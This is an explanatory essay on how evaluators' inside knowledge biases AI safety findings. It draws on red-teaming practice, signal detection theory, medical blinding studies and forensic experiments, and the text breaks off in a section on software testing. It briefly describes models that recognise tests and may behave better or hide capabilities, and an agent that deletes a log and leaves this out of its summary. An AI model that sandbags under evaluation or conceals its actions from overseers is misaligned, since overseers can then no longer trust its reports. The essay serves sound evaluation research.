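# How an evaluator's inside knowledge of an AI system biases safety findings

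## What can an evaluator know about an AI system, and how could it change the findings?

A safety evaluation assesses what harm an AI system could do, or help someone do, and whether the safeguards against that harm work. Developers evaluate their own models before release. Government institutes, specialist firms and academics also evaluate them, and AI models now do part of the work. Any person, team or model in this role is an *evaluator*.

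Many evaluators know things about a system that ordinary users do not, such as how the developer trained it, which protections it has, what its designers wanted from it, and what earlier tests found. Medical researchers treat this kind of knowledge as a possible source of bias, and in many trials the people who assess the patients do not know who got the new drug. The case for withholding such knowledge from AI evaluators is less clear, because the knowledge that might bias their judgement also helps them find some of the failures.

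### Who tests, and what counts as a finding

The AI Security Institute is the British government body that tests the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four methods. In automated tests, a model answers large sets of questions and a second language model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model freely. Uplift studies compare people who use the AI with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine.

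A *red team* is a group of evaluators who try to make a system fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American Cold War exercises used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to probe the security of classified systems. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six AI exercises and found teams of hand-picked experts, crowds of online workers or conference visitors, and language models that carried out the attacks. These teams start with very different knowledge of the system. The crowds had limited time and could only send prompts and read the replies, while the experts had more time and sometimes got a version of the model without its guardrails.

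Those guardrails are *mitigations*, measures meant to prevent harmful behaviour. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a filter, a separate program that scans users' messages and the model's answers and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Mitigations make test results hard to interpret. When a model gives no useful answer to a question about nerve agents, an outsider using the chat window often cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has it but refused to share it, or had its answer blocked by a filter.

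Red teams commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counted as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish this judge from the true standard, which they call the "oracle". The oracle is a precise rule for which responses are undesirable, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks company policy. The judge that testers use in practice may be a person, a word-matching script or a language model, and it often approximates the standard poorly. The standard can be poor as well. For example, "the response contains the word *hibiscus*" is a precise definition of failure but has nothing to do with safety. A finding therefore always depends on a judge's verdict about a piece of behaviour, and what the judge knew when giving that verdict may matter.

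### Access, information and the kinds of inside knowledge

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates *model access*, which is what an evaluator can do to a system, from *model information*, which is what the evaluator has been told about it. It treats the time allowed as a further matter. Access ranges from black-box, where the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, through grey-box, with a partial view of the model's internals, to white-box, with a full view and the freedom to train the model further. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines white-box access differently, to include sight of the training data.

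The distinction between access to a system and knowledge of it is useful for studying bias. A developer can switch off the filters for a tester without explaining what they look for, which lets the tester do more. It can also give the filters' full design to a tester who works through the public chat window, which gives that tester more expectations about how the system will behave. Access and knowledge do overlap, since anyone who can turn a filter on and off will soon work out what it blocks.

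The most technical kind of inside knowledge covers the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, and its *activations*, the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. Evaluators can use these to look for internal signs of lying, for example, and to bring out behaviour that prompting alone has missed.

A developer may name only the topics it left out of the training data, give the proportions of what it included, or let the evaluator query the dataset. Charnock and colleagues want more disclosure because it helps an evaluator infer which dangerous things the model may have learnt. Disclosure about mitigations and the deployed product also varies. Some evaluators might get only a list of safeguards and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before any user input. Others might see the filters themselves, their thresholds, and the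 examples from which the model learnt to refuse. For earlier results, a developer may share complete internal reports with transcripts of red-team sessions, or only a yes or no. OpenAI once gave METR, an outside evaluator, only an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

*Design intent*, meaning what the developer wanted the system to do, usually reaches evaluators as a specification or a usage policy. Charnock and colleagues group the specification with training data, but it belongs in its own category because it describes what the system should do, while weights, data and old test results concern what it does or did. An evaluator can use the specification to judge the system's behavior or to excuse it.

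Two further kinds of information are too ordinary to appear in Charnock and colleagues' four categories. One is the model's identity. An evaluator who knows which company made a model also knows that company's reputation. The other is what depends on the verdict, such as a launch date, a contract, or a threshold that would oblige the developer to add costly protections. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) name conflicted incentives and confirmation bias as threats to a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) when the developer writes its own.

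Charnock and colleagues argue that with more access and information, evaluators would miss fewer dangerous capabilities and overstate fewer. The two main drawbacks they weigh against this are leaks and the strain on developers' staff. A different kind of drawback would arise if what evaluators read shifted their judgement. Seeing where this could affect the findings requires looking at each part of an evaluation.

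### Searching and judging

In *searching*, an evaluator produces behaviour that might be a failure. In *judging*, someone decides whether it is one. The same person often does both within a minute, so the two are easy to run together. Take a single failure that the system really has. The chance that it ends up in a report is

P(failure reported) = P(produced) × P(recognised, given produced) × P(reported, given recognised).

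Inside knowledge can push each of these up or down.

A tester first has to produce the failure. If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of producing it, then P(produced) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Inside knowledge can change both p and n. A tester who has read that a filter handles only English will try Welsh early, which raises p. But a tester who has read that the last team found nothing in some area may make only 50 attempts there, where a tester without that knowledge would have made 300. Even if the knowledge doubles p from 1% to 2%, the informed tester has a 64% chance of producing the failure, compared with 95% for the other tester.

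Inside knowledge can narrow a tester's search as well as direct it. A tester with a diagram of the filters may spend all their time on the filters and never try the long, ordinary conversation in which the model goes wrong. But testers without inside knowledge won't necessarily search more broadly. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with limited time who kept returning to the same risk area because it easily produced harmful outputs, while areas that were harder to attack could go entirely untested.

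Inside knowledge can help an evaluator recognize failures, because some behavior is a failure only if it breaks a rule. If the policy forbids a model to reveal its system prompt, a tester who has read the policy will catch a partly disguised leak that an outsider would take for small talk. But a tester who knows that the designers wanted a playful companion may mistake a veiled threat for play. A judge needs to know the policy to apply it, but doesn't need to know *why* the model behaved as it did, because the reason for a threat doesn't make it less of a threat. Blinding evaluators is difficult largely because developers often put the rule and the reason in the same document.

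Testers may recognise a failure and still not report it because it was on the developer's list of known problems, because they have heard that a fix is coming, or because they know the trouble that reporting it would cause. Inside knowledge can also lead testers to report more. Someone who knows how customers will use the system can see why an odd-looking output matters, and so will write it up.

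Because the factors multiply, opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose *naive* testers, who have no inside knowledge, produce a failure 30% of the time, recognise it in 80% of those cases and report 90% of what they recognise. *Informed* testers produce it 40% of the time, recognise it in 60% of those cases and report the same 90%. Both groups report the failure 21.6% of the time. In a study that counted only reports, knowledge would appear to make no difference, even though it made testers better at producing the failure and worse at recognising it.

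Chouldechova and colleagues treat the information available to attackers as one of the conditions that define what an attack success rate measures. On that view, an informed team's rate estimates the danger from an attacker who knows the defences, while a naive team's rate estimates the danger from one who does not. Because these are different quantities, a higher rate for the informed team is not evidence that it judged better or that the naive team did its job badly.

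### Skill and threshold

The formula above covers only real failures, but judges also flag acceptable behaviour. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, accounts for both missed failures and false alarms.

We can model each transcript as giving the judge some amount of evidence that something went wrong. Failures give more evidence on average than acceptable transcripts, but the two groups overlap, and the judge flags every transcript above a certain level. *Discriminability*, written d′ ("d-prime"), represents the judge's skill and is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the level at which the judge starts to flag, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. The higher c is, the more evidence the judge needs before calling something a failure, and c is negative when that level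 is below the midpoint.

If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the failures centre on d′/2 and the acceptable transcripts on −d′/2. Then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

The hit rate is the share of failures that the judge flags, and it is the middle factor in the three-part formula. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable transcripts that the judge flags. Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve lying below x, and z is the inverse of Φ. Researchers can work backwards from the two observed rates to d′ and c, since d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) and c is minus half the sum of the same two z-values. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give an example where d′ = 2 and c = −0.5, which produces a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%.

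Now give a judge 1,000 transcripts, of which 50 contain failures.

| Judge | Transcripts flagged | Real failures caught | False alarms | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, c = −0.5 | 340 | 47 | 293 | 3 |
| d′ = 2, c = 0 | 193 | 42 | 151 | 8 |
| d′ = 2, c = 0.5 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 15 |
| d′ = 3, c = 0 | 110 | 47 | 63 | 3 |

When c moves from 0 to 0.5, the flags fall from about 193 to 98 and the missed failures rise from about 8 to 15. A developer who saw only the flags might think the model had become safer, although neither the model nor the judge's skill has changed. The share of correct verdicts would not correct that impression. It rises from 84% to 92%, because acceptable transcripts outnumber failures nineteen to one and the more reluctant judge clears more of the acceptable ones. Flag counts also can't distinguish a reluctant judge from a more skilled one. The judge in the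 last row has greater skill and flags nearly as few transcripts as the reluctant judge in the row above, but misses only 3 failures.

A higher threshold is not always a mistake. The best place for it depends on how common failures are and on what each kind of error costs. If a fraction q of the transcripts are failures, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − q)/q) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)].

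With 5% failures, d′ = 2, and misses and false alarms treated as equally bad, the best value of c is about 1.47. The judge then flags about 22 transcripts and misses about 34 of the 50 failures. Setting c = 0 would be best only if a miss were nineteen times as bad as a false alarm. So a judge who learns that earlier tests found very little has a sound statistical reason to demand more evidence before flagging a transcript. The problem arises if someone later treats the new verdict as independent support for the earlier results, because that counts those results twice.

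Instructions and stakes seem to move people's threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Jurors also require more evidence when the penalty is severe. An evaluator who knows that a bad finding will stop a product launch is in a somewhat similar position.

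Language models can show the same pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation was either right or broke exactly one of the user's requirements, and the reviews always included one that exposed any error. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same but varied the assistant's account of how it had checked them. The models caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors whatever the account, but as it grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Two frontier models were hardly affected. The researchers also varied whether the reviews carried the restaurants' names, which reduced the effect but did not remove it. Because the evidence was always visible, the experiment cannot show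 what happens when errors are hard to find, which are the errors safety evaluators mostly worry about.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same measures to 13 models deciding whether to refuse a request. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm. The type of system prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in threshold (c) that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of that in skill (d′). All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The models were judging users' requests, not test results, so the study applies to evaluators only by analogy. Still, it makes it plausible that a briefing changes an AI judge's threshold more readily than its skill.

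These measures assume equal widths, which is often doubtful, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that checking this assumption takes graded ratings rather than yes-or-no verdicts. Inside knowledge may also shift the threshold unevenly. In the example of the playful companion, if "it was only playing" fits the real threats better than it fits the harmless transcripts, it lowers the apparent evidence for the failures in particular. The two groups then move closer together and the calculated d′ falls, so explaining failures away can look like a loss of skill.

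### Three meanings of "blind"

*Blinding* an evaluator means withholding information that could bias their part of the work. People in AI testing also use "blind" for two other arrangements, neither of which reduces this bias.

In one kind of blinding, the developer and the evaluator keep secrets from each other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats this as a conflict of needs, because each side may need material that the other holds. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls Google DeepMind's pilot double-blind in the sense that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test prompts. The evaluators did know that they were testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model named in OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class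 AI model*. This kind of encryption protects property and keeps test questions from leaking, but it does not change the evaluator's expectations.

In the other arrangement, the tested model is the blind party because it does not know it is being tested. This has become hard to achieve. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, a model would rank the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, which is a d′ of roughly 1.0 to 1.7 on the equal-width assumption. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or hide what it can do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to have recognised the evaluation,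 a problem that an unbiased judge would also have faced.

A modest form of blinding can guard against evaluator bias. Gupta and Tanwisuth used a language model to sort more than two million responses into categories such as refusal, clarification and safe help. They gave it only the response and withheld the system prompt, so it could not base its label on what the prompt had asked for. This was possible because the responses already existed when the judging began. An evaluator who is still searching for failures has no finished transcript to read, and may never produce a particular failure without knowing some fact about the system.

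## How much does unblinded assessment distort results in medicine, laboratories and forensics?

Medical researchers have measured on a large scale how an assessor's knowledge affects their verdicts. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo or usual care. An *outcome assessor* later judges how each patient has done. An unblinded assessor knows who got which treatment, and may hope or expect that the new one works. If that hope or expectation shifts the verdicts, the trial has *observer bias*.

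### Two assessors for the same patient

The simplest way to look for this bias is to compare trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not, but the two groups tend to differ in other ways too. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found that trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of properly concealing the allocation sequence, which stops staff from foreseeing the next patient's treatment. They also had twice the odds of complete outcome data. A gap between the two groups' results could therefore come from blinding or from any of these other differences.

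Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor had judged the same outcome, in nearly all cases in the same patients. The treatment, the randomisation and the patients' health are then the same for both assessors, so none of them can explain a difference in the verdicts. Such trials are rare, and from about 4,000 search hits the team found 21 with usable data, covering 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was.

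A binary outcome has two possible values, here failure and success. The odds of failure are the failures divided by the successes. The *odds ratio* divides the odds under the new treatment by the odds under the comparison, so a value below 1 favours the new treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues then divided the unblinded assessor's odds ratio by the blinded assessor's. If this *ratio of odds ratios* is below 1, the unblinded assessor saw a larger benefit. Here is an invented trial with 100 patients in each group:

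| Assessor | New treatment: failures / successes | Comparison: failures / successes | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 30 / 70 | 40 / 60 | 0.64 |
| Unblinded | 22 / 78 | 40 / 60 | 0.42 |

In the example, the unblinded odds ratio divided by the blinded one is 0.42/0.64, or about 0.66. In the 21 real trials, the pooled ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. The exaggeration was smaller, at 22%, when measured with risk ratios, which compare plain proportions of failures rather than odds.

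The ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessor was not the more optimistic one. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average ratio as a correction factor because it mixes trials whose assessors were probably neutral with trials whose assessors had strong leanings, where the bias must be larger than the average.

### How a few verdicts can do the damage

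In the 12 trials with the relevant data, the paired assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Changing the verdict on a median of 2.5 patients per trial, about 3% of those assessed, would have removed the bias.

The invented trial shows how these figures fit together. Suppose that in the new-treatment group the unblinded assessor changes 17 of the blinded assessor's failures to successes and 9 successes to failures. In the comparison group, the unblinded assessor changes 9 verdicts in each direction. The two assessors disagree about 44 of the 200 patients, so they agree about 78% of them. Thirty-six of the disagreements cancel out, but the remaining eight all favour the new treatment and move the odds ratio from 0.64 to 0.42.

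High agreement between assessors is therefore poor evidence that they are unbiased. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, a later review by the same group (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), found the largest gap between blinded and unblinded assessors in a trial of a filler for facial wrinkles. That trial used a rating scale on which other researchers had measured agreement of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Training assessors until they agree can reduce random error without reducing a bias they share.

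In the 2012 data, unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded assessors in both groups, with a total of 984 against 1,335, a drop of 26%. The drop was 35% in the new-treatment groups and still 18% in the comparison groups, where the assessors had less reason for enthusiasm. A trial reports the difference between two groups, so leniency towards both partly cancels out. A safety evaluation often has no comparison group and simply reports the number of failures, so the full 26% drop would carry into its result.

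### Scales, waiting times and a bias that ran backwards

Many outcomes are scores, such as ratings of depression or disability. To compare trials that used different scales, researchers divide the difference between the two groups by the standard deviation of the scores. In the 2013 review of 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors added 0.23 of a standard deviation to the apparent benefit (interval 0.06 to 0.40). Blinded assessors found a benefit of 0.34, so unblinded assessors exaggerated it by 68%, though the interval is wide, from 14% to 230%.

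Knowing the treatment may not explain all of that, because in ten of the 16 trials the two assessors also used different procedures. In the wrinkle trial, for example, the investigator who had given the injections looked at the patient's face, while three blinded investigators looked at photographs, which may hide small improvements. The average gap was 0.30 in those ten trials. In the other six, where the procedure was the same, it was 0.09, with an interval that includes zero. Hróbjartsson and colleagues did not think the different procedures had influenced their result, and the intervals for the two groups overlap widely. Still, the effect of knowledge alone may well be smaller than the headline figure.

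The group's review of outcomes that measure how long something takes, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014), found 18 trials, of which 11 had usable data. These trials report hazard ratios, which compare how fast events such as relapses occur in a trial's two treatment groups. Across the 11 trials, the ratio of unblinded to blinded hazard ratios was 0.88 (interval 0.69 to 1.12), so there was no clear bias.

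But that average combined two opposite tendencies. Four of the trials compared a new oral form of a drug for cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection, with the older intravenous form. Unblinded assessors in those trials favoured the older form, with a ratio of 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82). In the other seven trials they favoured the new treatment, with a ratio of 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93). This 27% exaggeration is less certain than it looks, because it depends on excluding the four trials that went the other way. Plausibly, doctors in those four trusted the intravenous drug more than the oral one. If so, unblinded assessors lean towards whichever treatment they already believe in, whether it is new or old.

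### The study that found no average effect

The largest challenge to these reviews comes from the MetaBLIND study, of which Hróbjartsson is also the last-named author. Moustgaard and colleagues expected the study to confirm the value of blinding, but it did not.

A *meta-analysis* pools the results of several trials on the same question. Moustgaard and colleagues searched the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of reviews of medical evidence, for meta-analyses that included at least one trial with blinding and one without. They compared the two kinds of trial within each meta-analysis and then averaged the differences. The full dataset had 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials. Blinding the assessors of subjective outcomes made no clear difference. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.18, based on 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials. Blinding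 patients or care providers made no clear difference either. The effect also did not grow with the subjectivity of the outcome. The ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, the reverse of what one would expect, though the intervals are wide.

Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that blinding may matter less than people think, that the data may be too imprecise, or that comparisons between trials may be unreliable. Some of these explanations can be tested against the published numbers.

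The estimates conflict partly because they are imprecise. MetaBLIND's interval excludes an average exaggeration of 36% but includes values up to 14%. The 2012 review's interval runs from 4% to 57%. An average exaggeration between 4% and 14% would fit both.

Another possibility is that MetaBLIND mislabelled trials. If some "blinded" trials really had unblinded assessors, and the reverse, the two groups would look more alike than they are. Suppose that a fraction *e* of each group belongs in the other. Then, roughly,

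log(observed ratio) = (1 − 2*e*) × log(true ratio).

An *e* of about a third would turn a true ratio of 0.64 into 0.86, the edge of MetaBLIND's interval. If the true ratio is 0.76, as Hróbjartsson and colleagues found in the 12 trials with the most detailed data, *e* would need to be about 22% to produce the same result.

Errors on this scale do occur in some reviews. *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors* checked 8,656 judgments by Cochrane reviewers and found that 22% did not follow Cochrane's handbook. The figure was 38% among judgments that a trial had a low risk of this bias. But MetaBLIND used Cochrane's judgments only to find candidate meta-analyses. Two members of the team then classified each trial independently, and they wrote to some of the trials' investigators when the publication was unclear. They still had to make assumptions, such as normally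 counting everyone in a placebo-controlled drug trial as blinded if its report used the phrase "double blind". Too few trials had explicit descriptions for them to repeat the analysis with those alone. Mislabelling has probably weakened MetaBLIND's result, but it is hard to believe that a third of the labels were wrong.

Differences in quality between the trials are a less promising explanation. Trials without blinding tend to have other flaws, which usually inflate the apparent benefit and so should have made blinding look more important. Moustgaard and colleagues note that the opposite could happen if trials that imitate ordinary practice, with all sorts of patients who don't always take their medicine, find smaller benefits and are also less likely to use blinding. The ratio stayed between 1.02 and 1.04 when they adjusted for trial size, missing data, allocation concealment and patient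 blinding, but they could adjust for only one factor at a time, and nobody had recorded how closely each trial resembled ordinary practice.

The best explanation may be that the two projects studied different kinds of trial. Of the 21 trials in the 2012 review, 15 tested surgery or another procedure, and 17 had clearly subjective outcomes. Of MetaBLIND's 46 meta-analyses on assessor blinding, one concerned surgery and eight had highly subjective outcomes. A surgeon judging the result of an operation has more at stake than a nurse reading a blood pressure monitor. For the eight highly subjective meta-analyses, MetaBLIND's interval runs from 0.75 to 1.63, which is compatible with a sizeable bias. Selection may widen the gap further, because investigators may be most likely to pay for a second, blinded assessor where they fear bias. And where everyone agrees that blinding is essential, there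 are no unblinded trials for a study like MetaBLIND to compare.

Later work has not settled the question. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) gathered 47 studies of blinding. Three compared assessors within the same trials and gave a combined ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). Twelve compared different trials, as MetaBLIND did, and gave 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). Since other studies of this design did find a bias, the design alone can't explain MetaBLIND's null result. The paper also reports an adjusted estimate of 1.04, but this rests on one study with 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, which must be MetaBLIND, so it adds no independent support. In acupuncture trials, where blinding is difficult in practice, Long, Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect from blinding either participants or assessors.

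This evidence suggests that unblinded assessment produces a modest bias on average, with almost none in many trials and a great deal in some. It does not support assuming that every unblinded assessor exaggerates by a third.

### When the outcome is a harm

Most of this research concerns benefits, but safety evaluators look for harms, so *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* is closer to their work. In its analysis of assessors, which covers 858 drug trials, knowing the treatment seems to have made no difference to how assessors classified harms. The ratio of odds ratios for unblinded assessors was 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07), and it was practically the same for subjective outcomes.

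Blinding care providers and participants did matter. When care providers knew the treatment, the odds ratio for harm was about a third lower (ratio 0.68, interval 0.53 to 0.87, after excluding trials with no harmful events). When participants knew it, the ratio was 0.64 (0.42 to 0.97). MetaBLIND provides tentative evidence of a similar effect. In its 20 meta-analyses of harms, the ratio for trials without double blinding was 0.64, although that interval just includes 1.

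The loss may happen before anyone judges the harm. A patient has to mention a headache, and a doctor has to ask about it and write it down, before an assessor can decide whether it counts as a side effect. Knowledge would then affect whether a harm is discovered at all, which is one part of the three-part formula for reported failures. These comparisons are between trials and have the weaknesses of that design, but they give reason to doubt that blinding the final assessor will always be enough.

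### Rats that ran as expected

Laboratory experiments can show this earlier stage directly, because the researcher controls what people believe. In *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, Rosenthal and Fode (1963) gave 12 psychology students five rats each. They told half the students that their rats came from a line bred to do well in mazes, and the other half that theirs came from a line bred to do badly. The rats were ordinary laboratory rats, handed out at random.

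The students ran each rat ten times a day for five days in a simple T-shaped maze. The supposedly bright rats averaged about 2.3 correct runs a day, compared with about 1.5 for the supposedly dull ones. Students who believed they had bright rats also rated them more pleasant and said they had handled them more gently.

Some of the gap may come from generous scoring. But if gentle handling made the rats calmer and more willing to run, they did perform better, and a blinded scorer watching a film of the maze would also have recorded the improvement. Similarly, if an AI tester gives up early on a model that is supposed to be robust, careful judging of the transcripts cannot recover the failures that further testing would have found.

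In *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) searched the text of a very large number of biology papers. They found that blind methods were uncommon and that papers which did not mention them tended to report stronger statistical significance. They also matched roughly eighty pairs of evolutionary biology papers describing similar experiments, one done blind and one not. The unblinded experiment usually had the larger effect. Unlike MetaBLIND, this comparison suggested bias, but it has the same weakness, since biologists who work blind may also be more careful in other ways.

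### Fingerprint examiners and their own old cases

Forensic examiners resemble AI evaluators more closely than doctors do. An examiner judges a fixed piece of evidence, for example by deciding whether a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene came from the same finger as a suspect's print. The police may also have told the examiner a good deal about the case.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, showed five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that each had declared a match in real casework some years earlier. They did not reveal where the pair came from. Instead, they told each examiner that it was the pair that had led the FBI to wrongly link Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three of the five now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide,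 and one stood by the original verdict.

Each examiner served as their own comparison, so differences in skill between people can't explain the result. But examiners sometimes contradict themselves for no particular reason, and with five people and no control condition, the experiment could not measure how often. The story they heard was also atypical, since it amounted to telling them the answer.

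In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton addressed both problems. Six examiners each received eight pairs of fingerprints from their own past cases, for a total of 48 decisions. For half the pairs, the researchers added a remark that an examiner might hear at work and that suggested the earlier verdict was wrong, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. The examiners reversed four of the 24 decisions that came with a remark and two of the 24 that came without one.

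The difference between four reversals and two could easily be due to chance, so this experiment is weak evidence that context sways experts, although people often cite it as proof. It is better evidence that the verdicts were unstable to begin with, since four of the six examiners contradicted themselves at least once.

Later experiments strengthen the case for context bias in forensics. *Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (Cooper and Meterko, 2019) reviewed 29 studies, 11 on fingerprints and the rest across 13 other fields. Among the studies of practising or trainee examiners, information about the suspect or the crime influenced conclusions in nine of the 11 that tested it, and knowledge of a previous examiner's decision did so in all four that tested it. These counts don't show how large the effects were, and journals may be more willing to publish experiments that find bias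 than ones that don't. The result for previous decisions is still a concern for AI evaluation, because testers routinely read what earlier testers concluded.

The distortion also depends on how difficult the comparison is. In *When Emotions Get the Better of Us* (2005), Dror, Péron and colleagues had 27 volunteers compare fingerprints after reading about violent crimes and seeing disturbing photographs. The volunteers declared more matches when the prints were ambiguous, but the photographs had no effect when the prints clearly differed.

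A confession contains no information about the ridges on a fingertip, so a fingerprint examiner doesn't need to know about it. Other information is both useful and biasing, so some laboratories control the order in which examiners receive it, a method called linear sequential unmasking. AI evaluators would find this harder with a policy document that mixes rules and reasons.

### Which of these conditions hold for an AI transcript?

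Holman and colleagues expect bias to be strongest when researchers are measuring something subjective, expect a particular result and have an incentive to get it. The fingerprint experiments suggest a fourth condition, that the evidence is ambiguous. Some of these conditions have better support than others. Textbooks stress subjectivity, and in the 2012 review the ratio was indeed 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. But the trend was not statistically significant in that review or the 2013 one, and it was reversed in MetaBLIND.

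Some AI findings require little judgement. If an agent's task is to retrieve a hidden flag from a target computer, a judge who knows the model's whole history will reach the same verdict as one who knows nothing about it, because the agent either has the flag or doesn't. Other findings depend almost entirely on interpretation. If an agent deletes a log file during a long task and later leaves this out of its summary, the judge has to decide whether that was concealment, carelessness or ordinary tidying up, and the transcript may be consistent with all three. Many of the failures that worry safety researchers most, such as deception and sabotage, are ambiguous in this way, much like a smudged fingerprint.

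Evaluators also often expect a particular result. They may know that the developer trained the model specifically against deception, or that the previous team found none. A developer's own staff may be counting the failures of a safeguard they spent months working on, which puts them in the position of the surgeon rather than the nurse.

Informed judges can be too harsh as well as too lenient. The retinitis assessors favoured the old treatment, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that some conscientious assessors overcorrect and become biased against the treatment they are expected to favour. A red team whose reputation depends on finding failures may expect them everywhere, as may an auditor who has heard that somebody planted a flaw in the model. Two evaluators with the same inside knowledge could therefore err in opposite directions, and averaging their results could hide the bias.

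AI judging has an advantage over medical examination because a transcript doesn't change between readings. A blinded and an informed judge can read the same words, so the doubts about photographs and live examinations don't apply. But serious failures are often rare, so a few verdicts can change the failure rate substantially. Suppose a blinded judge finds ten serious failures in 1,000 transcripts, and an informed judge explains away four of them but otherwise agrees. Their verdicts match on 99.6% of the transcripts, yet the failure rate is 40% lower under the informed judge. If the developer delays any launch with eight or more failures, this one would go ahead only if the developer used the informed judge's count.

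## In software testing, do people who know the design find different flaws?

A blinded judge can rule only on failures that someone has already produced. Software testing is a good place to study the search for failures, because researchers can give the same program to testers with different information and compare the flaws they find.

### Boxes and blind tests

Security testers, like AI evaluators, call a test black-box, grey-box or white-box depending on what the tester starts with. For ordinary software, a black-box tester has only the running system. A grey-box tester might have a partial diagram of the network. A white-box tester has the running system, the source code (the instructions that programmers wrote) and often the design documents. *Penetration testing*, which means attacking a system as an intruder would, doesn't require the source code (Metro, 2020, *An Empirical Case Study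 to Compare the Effectiveness and Efficiency*). *Static analysis* requires the source code because it examines the code without running it.

The Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual, or OSSTMM, also classifies tests by what the defenders know. In its blind test, the tester knows nothing about the defences, but the defenders know that the test is coming. In its double-blind test, the tester is equally uninformed and the defenders don't know that the test is coming. In its "reversal" test, the tester is fully informed and the defenders know nothing about the test. Unlike in a drug trial, the second uninformed party in the double-blind test is the staff under attack, whose response is part of what the test measures.

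Clients sometimes keep testers uninformed to find out how far an outsider could get and how long it would take. Researchers may do so to stop one search from influencing the next.

### Reading the code and attacking from outside

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner (2011) compared source-code review with black-box testing on nine versions of one web application. Each version had a different professional team, which built it from the same specification in 30 hours for a programming contest. Finifter read the code of all nine and confirmed each suspected flaw by writing an attack that exploited it. The researchers then ran an automated attack tool against the running applications.

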